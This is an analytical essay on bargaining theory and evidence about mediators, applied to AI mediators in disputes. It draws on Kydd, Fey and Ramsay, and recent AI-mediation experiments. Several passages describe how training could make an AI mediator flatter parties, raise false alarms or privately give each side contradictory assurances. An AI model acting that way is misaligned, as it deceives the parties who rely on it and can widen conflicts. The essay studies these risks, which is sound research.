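In 1982, after Argentina had invaded the Falkland Islands, the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn General Galtieri that Britain would fight if talks failed. Galtieri replied that the British wouldn't. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, Russian officials warned Slobodan Milosevic to take a NATO ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that the outcomes differed because of who gave the warnings. Haig sympathised with Britain and would have wanted Argentina to withdraw even if Britain was bluffing, so his warning, though true, was no evidence that Britain would fight. Russia was on Serbia's side and had no such motive to frighten it. Kydd acknowledges that Andrew Stigler doubts both that Russia still sided with Milosevic and that the threat of invasion mattered.

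A neutral mediator who cares only about peace is in much the same position as Haig. In Kydd's model, A makes one offer, and the mediator knows something about B's willingness to fight. In his example, A starts with 0.6 of the prize but has only a 40% chance of winning a war, which would cost A 0.3. War's cost to B is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4, and only B knows it. If it is below 0.2, B would rather fight than accept the present division. The mediator has a clue about whether B's cost is above or below 0.2, which is right 60% of the time. The table applies Kydd's formulas to four mediators, assuming that A treats whatever the mediator says as an honest report.

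| What the mediator tells A | A's offer to B | Average risk of war | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always that B will probably yield | 0.50 | 25% | 0.400 |
| Nothing | 0.55 | 12.5% | 0.406 |
| Whatever the clue indicates | 0.50 or 0.58 | 12.5% | 0.410 |
| Always that B will probably fight | 0.58 | 4% | 0.403 |

Flattery doubles the risk of war, and constant warnings cut it by two-thirds. A mediator who wants only peace will therefore always warn A. A can work this out, so it ignores the warning.

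The honest mediator helps A the most but does not make war less likely, because A demands more after good news, when the risk of war is 20%, and offers more after bad news, when it is 5%. Kydd says that mediation reduces the likelihood of conflict, and in his model it does so if B is more likely to have a high cost. If that cost could be anything up to 0.7, honest reports would lower the risk of war from 29% to 21%. So an honest mediator should make a deal more likely than a flattering one would, but may not do better than one who says nothing.

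Kydd's solution is a mediator who also wants A to keep a large share. Such a mediator would be glad to tell A that B will yield, so A can believe it when it says that B will not. If war would harm the mediator as much as it harms A, the mediator in the illustration must care about A's share between 78% and 138% as much as A does. A mediator with less bias raises false alarms, and one with more urges A to concede nothing even when A would prefer to give way if it knew the facts. A flatterer behaves like a mediator with too much bias, although it wants A's approval rather than a larger share for A.

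The historical support for this is suggestive. Kydd cites Patrick Regan's finding that conflicts last longer when outsiders intervene neutrally than when they take a side. He also cites Christopher Gelpi's study of crises between 1918 and 1988, which found that challengers did worse when the mediator was their own ally, as if the ally had talked them into conceding. But many of those allies were great powers, and Kydd admits they may have used threats and rewards as well as persuasion.

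### Wanting a deal and wanting approval

A mediator who wants a deal will lean towards cautious assessments, and one who wants approval will lean towards optimistic ones. An AI mediator could acquire either tendency in training. Developers would encourage false alarms if they rewarded it for settlements, and flattery if they rewarded it for good ratings from each party.

Rewarding the mediator for both aims would not necessarily balance them. The mediator could satisfy both by telling each party that its position is strong and that the other side is determined to fight. The praise could still eliminate the bargaining range, and if it did, no warning about the opponent's determination would restore it.

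A flatterer has one advantage over Kydd's neutral peacemaker, which is that people tend to trust it. Kydd's biased mediator is normally credible to only one side. A flatterer that meets each side privately can seem to be on both sides, and people in the *Science* experiments trusted an approving AI more than a critical one. In an earlier theory of advice by Randall Calvert, which Kydd mentions, advisers simply lean one way, and a recommendation in the other direction is highly informative. By that reasoning, an AI known for encouraging people could deliver a very effective warning, but only if it sometimes gives bad news. If it never predicts a fight when the opponent is weak, a party that hears it predict one can be sure the prediction is true.

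A mediator can be credible without being biased. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that mediators from democracies have more to lose by deceiving people, because the press is more likely to find out. Kydd's later article, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), finds that bias can be a handicap. If a mediator has to persuade two sides to trust each other, and they will deal with the mediator only once, it will fail if it favours one side or wants only cooperation. Kydd considers a reputation for honesty as a possible remedy.

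The company behind an AI mediator might care about such a reputation if both parties received the records of all private sessions after the talks, because they could then see any contradictory assurances the mediator had given. But the parties would probably be less frank if they knew their sessions would be disclosed.

### What a go-between can learn

A mediator can correct a party's estimate only if it knows something the party doesn't. In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) prove that if the parties are uncertain only about each other's costs or resolve, a mediator that knows only what they tell it can't achieve anything they couldn't achieve by talking directly.

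In their example, war would cost B either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and A does best by making a hard offer that leads to war half the time. If B's cost is high, B would gain 0.4 by convincing A that it is low. B therefore has the same reason to lie to a mediator who will repeat its answer to A as it has to lie to A directly. If the mediator keeps the answer secret, B has no reason to lie, but A learns nothing. The mediator's own preferences don't change this, so neither flattery nor neutrality matters on this question.

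A mediator with independent knowledge can make a deal more likely. During a crisis between India and Pakistan in 1990, the American envoy Robert Gates showed both governments findings from US intelligence and war games, and told them that neither would benefit from a war. A message about the costs of war has an advantage over one about the odds of winning, because a mediator can give it to both sides without contradicting itself. If each side has underestimated its own costs, correcting both estimates widens the bargaining range at both ends.

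Fey and Ramsay also cite Burcu Savun, who used mediators' embassies, trade and alliances with the disputants to measure how much the mediators knew. Mediation had a predicted 1.4% chance of success when the mediator had no information by this measure, 6% when it had a little and 39.7% when it had a lot. But these ties also bring influence, so some of the difference may be due to pressure. *Third Party Knowledge and Success in Civil War Mediation* (2020) also links mediators' diplomatic knowledge to peace agreements between 1989 and 2005.

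An AI mediator has no embassy to gather information for it. Fey and Ramsay don't count news reports or material on the internet as independent knowledge, since the parties can find these themselves, and a language model gets most of what it knows from such sources. An AI that relies on public sources and the parties' own accounts would therefore tell fully rational parties very little about resolve. But parties who have misread the evidence may benefit from a second reading of it.

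Private sessions can be more useful when the doubt is about strength. Fey and Ramsay note that other theorists have reached different results in this case. Suppose each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only it knows which. A strong side beats a weak one 90% of the time, sides of equal strength are equally likely to win, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The mediator asks each side in private whether it is strong or weak.

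If the mediator always proposes terms that match the sides' answers, a weak side that admits its weakness gets 0.2 against a strong opponent. It would gain 0.30 on average by lying. The mediator could instead propose an equal split every time both sides are strong and a third of the time when only one is. A strong side offered an equal split then can't tell which opponent it faces. It puts the chance of a strong opponent at 75% and expects 0.5 from war, so it can accept the split, which also gives it 0.5. The weak side's average gain from lying falls to 0.20.

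A mediator in models of this kind must let some talks fail, even when it knows enough to save them, to deter the remaining lies. Kydd objects that no mediator who wanted peace would do this, and that the mediator in such models is an automaton. An AI mediator could be one if its designers fixed the rules in advance and let the parties check them, but a chatbot that adapts to whoever is talking would not be.

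Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024), in *Shuttle Diplomacy*, give the mediator more control over what each side learns. Their mediator meets the parties privately, helps each discover in stages what a settlement is worth to it, and proposes terms along the way. They show that this always makes an efficient settlement possible, whereas a single-stage procedure does not always do so. Telling the parties different things at different times is therefore not wrong in itself. This mediator controls how quickly a party discovers its real interests, without giving it a false idea of them as a flatterer would.

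### One forecast for both sides

A mediator who has to show both parties the same forecast can't flatter them both by overstating their chances, or frighten them both into a deal by understating them.

The parties may still read a shared forecast differently. Dickinson and Hunnicutt, in *Nonbinding Recommendations*, describe related research in which buyers and sellers bargained over a number, knowing that an arbitrator (a third party whose decision binds them) would choose it if they failed to agree. Giving both sides extra information about the awards, including the average of 500, reduced their optimism but did not eliminate it. Buyers, who wanted a low number, still expected 484, and sellers expected 516, a difference worth 8% of the money at stake.

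A mediator might do better by recommending a particular settlement, which the parties are free to reject. But this could also backfire. Cautious people settle partly because they dislike the gamble of leaving the decision to someone else, and a recommendation that the arbitrator will take into account makes the gamble smaller. Let *G* be the expectation gap, *V* the total amount the two sides would give up to avoid the gamble, and *γ* the weight the arbitrator gives to the recommendation. If the arbitrator ignores the parties' final offers and arbitration costs nothing, the width of the bargaining range in Dickinson and Hunnicutt's model is

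(1 − *γ*)²*V* − (1 − *γ*)*G*

If nobody makes a recommendation, *V* at 0.10 and *G* at 0.08 leave a narrow range of 0.02. A recommendation with a weight of one half would turn this into a shortfall of 0.015, unless it also brought the parties' expectations closer together. A recommendation with no weight leaves the gamble unchanged, so it can help by reducing optimism without any offsetting harm.

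Dickinson and Hunnicutt tested this with 77 pairs of people, who each played 20 three-minute rounds. They bargained over $2 a round and could exchange only numbers. In some rounds, a recommendation appeared on their screens halfway through. If they failed to agree, either they lost the money or a computerised arbitrator decided the outcome.

| What happened after a failure to agree | Failures without a recommendation | Failures with one |
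|---|---|---|
| The money disappeared | 11% | 11% |
| Arbitrator gave the recommendation no weight | 50% | 36% |
| Arbitrator gave it a weight of 20% | – | 42% |
| Arbitrator gave it a weight of 50% | – | 43% |
| Arbitrator gave it a weight of 80% | – | 37% |

The fall from 50% to 36% is the most informative result, but it narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.06 after adjusting for the pairs' experience). The recommendations were drawn at random from the same distribution as the awards. The players already knew that distribution, so a fully rational player would have learned nothing from the recommendations.

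Dickinson and Hunnicutt conclude that the recommendations worked by correcting optimism, because they made no difference when players who failed to agree lost the money and there was no arbitration award to be optimistic about. This is plausible, but only 11% of those rounds failed, which left little room for improvement. Dickinson and Hunnicutt also did not ask these players what they expected. Arbitration was free, so disputes were more common than they would be if the parties had to pay for it.

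The case in which a recommendation carries no weight is the relevant one for an AI mediator, because a chatbot's opinion does not bind a judge. The experiment is therefore encouraging, but settlements moved towards the recommended terms even though those terms were random. A careless or biased recommendation could produce more deals and still be unfair to one of the parties.

### Letting the parties find the bad news themselves

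Kydd's problem arises because a party has to take the mediator's word for something. It largely disappears if the mediator asks each party to list the weaknesses of its own case, because a party has no reason to distrust arguments it thought of itself. Listing weaknesses made settlements much more common in the accident case.

Fey and Ramsay's reasoning supports keeping the lists private, as the researchers did. A party that expected its opponent to learn what it wrote would have a strong reason to leave out the worst points. The mediator doesn't need to read the list either, and a sycophantic one perhaps shouldn't, because it might reassure the party about each item.

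### The case for warmth

A mediator can do all this without being cold. People who feel ignored may walk out before they hear any forecast, and a party that trusts the mediator may take bad news better. A mediator can also acknowledge a party's feelings without changing its view of its chances. "You have waited eight months for an answer, and it has cost you sleep" gives a litigant no reason to demand more, whereas "any judge would be appalled by this" does. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) reports that a survey by Kathy Douglas and Clare Coburn found that most mediators encourage the parties to express their emotions freely.

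The evidence that this produces deals is mixed. Fey and Ramsay describe an experiment in which 212 students simulated a border dispute between Ecuador and Peru. Pairs whose mediator could only relay messages and act as a sounding board reached agreement more often than pairs with no mediator, but they gained no more and may have gained less. Fey and Ramsay count the lack of gain as support for their theory. But the theory implies that such a mediator should change nothing, so the extra agreements suggest that being heard has some value of its own. In data on 688 real crises, mostly after 1945, Fey and Ramsay found that mediators who only carried information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended.

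Hale and Gratch tested an AI mediator in their own experiment with 164 disputes, each between a human seller and a buyer played by GPT-4o. The buyer said a basketball jersey was the wrong one, and the two sides had to settle a refund, two hostile reviews and possible apologies. Some disputes were mediated by a GPT-5 model, some by a novice recruited online, and some had no mediator. Everyone shared a single text chat, so there were no private sessions, but the mediator could see which issues mattered most to each side. A seller who walked away lost the chance of a bonus of up to $3.

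| | AI mediator | No mediator | Novice human mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 59 | 50 |
| Ended with someone walking away | 47.3% | 54.2% | 58.0% |

These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). The groups were so small that the results are compatible with an AI mediator preventing a quarter of all disputes from failing or making failure somewhat more common.

The AI did calm people down. Negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 before it spoke to 0.18 afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1, and neither of the other groups showed a significant fall. Another AI model scored the emotions, and its scores matched human ratings moderately well for anger but hardly at all for fear. The experiment offers some evidence that an AI can soothe an angry party, but doesn't yet show that soothing leads to a deal.

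The study also can't isolate the effect of warmth, because the AI both listened more actively than the novices and suggested trade-offs more often, at 38% of its opportunities to speak compared with 7% for the novices. For example, it proposed that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund and that both sides then update their reviews. When the two sides cared about different issues, the disputes the AI mediated tended to yield more joint value than those the novices mediated, although this result was also just short of significance.

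A mediator can make a deal more likely without changing anyone's beliefs about the odds, by finding trade-offs. In the running example, tilts of 0.15 each leave no division that both sides would accept. If the mediator found a trade-off that made a deal worth an extra 0.1 to the two sides, there would be exactly one. An AI that flattered people a little but was good at finding trade-offs might do more good than harm.

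### What nobody has yet tried with AI

Earlier work had raised hopes for AI mediators without testing one in a live conversation. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues showed observers what an AI and a novice would each have said in the same dispute, and 71 preferred the AI's intervention while 35 preferred the novice's. They also studied 98 live disputes with human mediators. When the mediator stepped in at about the moments an AI would have chosen, 11% of disputes failed, compared with 29% of the rest. That difference may be weak evidence of skill, since both the human and the AI would have kept quiet in a calm dispute, which counts as agreement.

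*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested non-binding recommendations from an AI mediator in more than 14,000 simulated mediations, based on 330 real civil disputes from China. The mediator drafts a solution, AI disputants argue over it, and each then accepts it, rejects it or says it is uncertain. AI models that tend to agree with people may also agree too readily with a mediator, so the acceptance rates are a doubtful guide to how human litigants would respond.

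No AI mediator took part in the experiments that support listing weaknesses, giving both sides the same forecast, or making recommendations that the arbitrator ignores. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, participants did not have to predict a judge's decision, so the AI could not exaggerate either side's chances of winning. Their design could test flattery if it added a private channel between the AI and each side, and a judge who decides the case if someone walks away.
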